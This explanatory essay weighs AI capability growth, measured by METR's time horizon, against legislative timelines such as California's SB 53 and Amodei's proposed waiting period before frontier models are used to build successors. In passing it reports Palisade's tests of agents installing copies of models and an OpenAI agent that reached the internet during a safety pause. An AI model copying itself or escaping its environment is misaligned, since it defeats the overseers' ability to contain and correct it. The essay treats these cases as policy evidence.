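METR measures how quickly models improve by giving them tasks that people have also done and rating each task by how long the people took. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. If that rate holds, the horizon will grow about tenfold in a year.

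SB 53 passed quickly for a bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The website TensorFeed also gives the signing and effective dates.

| Stage of SB 53 | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to signature | 265 days | 2.4 | 5.3-fold |
| Signature to effect | 94 days | 0.9 | 1.8-fold |
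| Whole process | 359 days | 3.3 | 9.7-fold |

Using the four-month doubling time from METR's original chart would lower the total to 2.9 doublings, or nearly eightfold growth. The bill gained its transparency and reporting rules only in July 2025, and counting from then would lower the total further. By the time those rules took effect, models could still do tasks more than twice as long as they could in July 2025.

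An EU law that passes at first reading takes 17 months on average, or 4.7 doublings of the time horizon. One that passes at second reading takes 39 months, or almost 11 doublings, which would increase the time horizon about 1,800-fold if the trend lasted that long.

AI progress makes some laws outdated sooner than others. A duty to report serious incidents still makes sense when models are ten times as capable, but a fixed technical threshold can go out of date much sooner. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, some of those models will fall outside the law. Legislators can let a regulator update the threshold, which is much faster than passing a new act.

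### Why growth in capability is not growth in harm

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, so a doubling of the horizon does not mean that the damage from AI has doubled. Harm depends on what people and agents do with that ability and on how well others are defended. A model that can work on a program for 27 hours may spend that time repairing security flaws. Infections also grow because existing cases cause new ones, whereas past harm from AI does not make models more capable.

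Progress is uneven across tasks as well. Developers can easily train models on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Models do worse where success depends on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Breaking into a server is more like the checkable tasks, because an agent can tell at once whether it has got in. Planning a long fraud against a suspicious victim probably depends more on judgment.

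Harm can also stay near zero while capability grows and rise suddenly once models can complete every step of a dangerous task. In Palisade's tests, the success rate at installing a copy of another model rose more than 13-fold in the nine months between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At METR's current rate, the time horizon would have grown less than sixfold in that time.

AI progress affects incident response because better models can shorten the doubling time of a harm. If a later model succeeded twice as often as Palisade's self-copying agents and worked at the same pace, the doubling time would fall from about 2.2 hours to 1.2. OpenAI's 61-minute sequence would still take less time than one doubling, but a company that took five and a half hours to respond, as OpenAI did on 19 July, would face 24-fold growth instead of less than sixfold. Companies therefore have to update their response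 plans as models improve, even if no incident has exposed a weakness.

### Amodei's waiting period

The best-known proposal for slowing AI progress is a compulsory wait between training a model and using it to build a better one. Amodei's proposed legislation for developers of the most advanced models includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities.

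Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

At METR's rate, one doubling takes about 110 days. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is 0.55 to 0.82 of a doubling, and Anthropic's wait is 0.13. A review that ends within 60 or 90 days can still describe a model close to the frontier, but a year-long legislative process cannot. An earlier METR study, described by Newsroom America, suggested that AI might already have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic. If so, one doubling there would take about 55 days, slightly less than the 60-day wait.

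A wait has the most effect when each model speeds up the work on the next. Suppose the next model takes 120 days to build, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. Five new models would then take 233 days, with the last taking about a week. If all research stopped for 60 days before work on each model began, the five would take 533 days. The wait would make the first model take one and a half times as long and the last nine times as long. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor in this sense.

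But research would not stop during the wait, because the company could continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock tested the proposal in a model of accelerating AI research from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were limited because the previous model was only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

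The estimate depends on one forecasting model, and a larger gap between successive models would make the wait more effective. Still, the main reason for the estimate is convincing, because a rule that withholds only the newest model does leave the company with nearly everything it had before.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, less than one doubling at METR's current rate.

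OpenAI's experience gives another reason to doubt that two weeks is enough. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring, yet an agent reached the internet on 20 September. This pause was for repairs rather than evaluation, but both depend on people finding the important problems in that time.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offered an alternative when OpenAI announced that pause, three months before Amodei's proposal. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means taking as long as it takes to meet reasonable safety standards. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if evaluators have found something alarming. A wait that ends only when the model passes agreed tests avoids this, but it gives the company a reason to argue for easier tests. Legislators could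 combine the two by setting a minimum wait and also requiring the model to pass the tests.

Others think a wait of this length would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

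The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control much more capable systems. If it takes a year or two, waits of 60 to 90 days could provide a useful part of that time, especially if companies lengthened them as progress accelerated. If it takes ten years, even a 90-day wait would cover very little of it.
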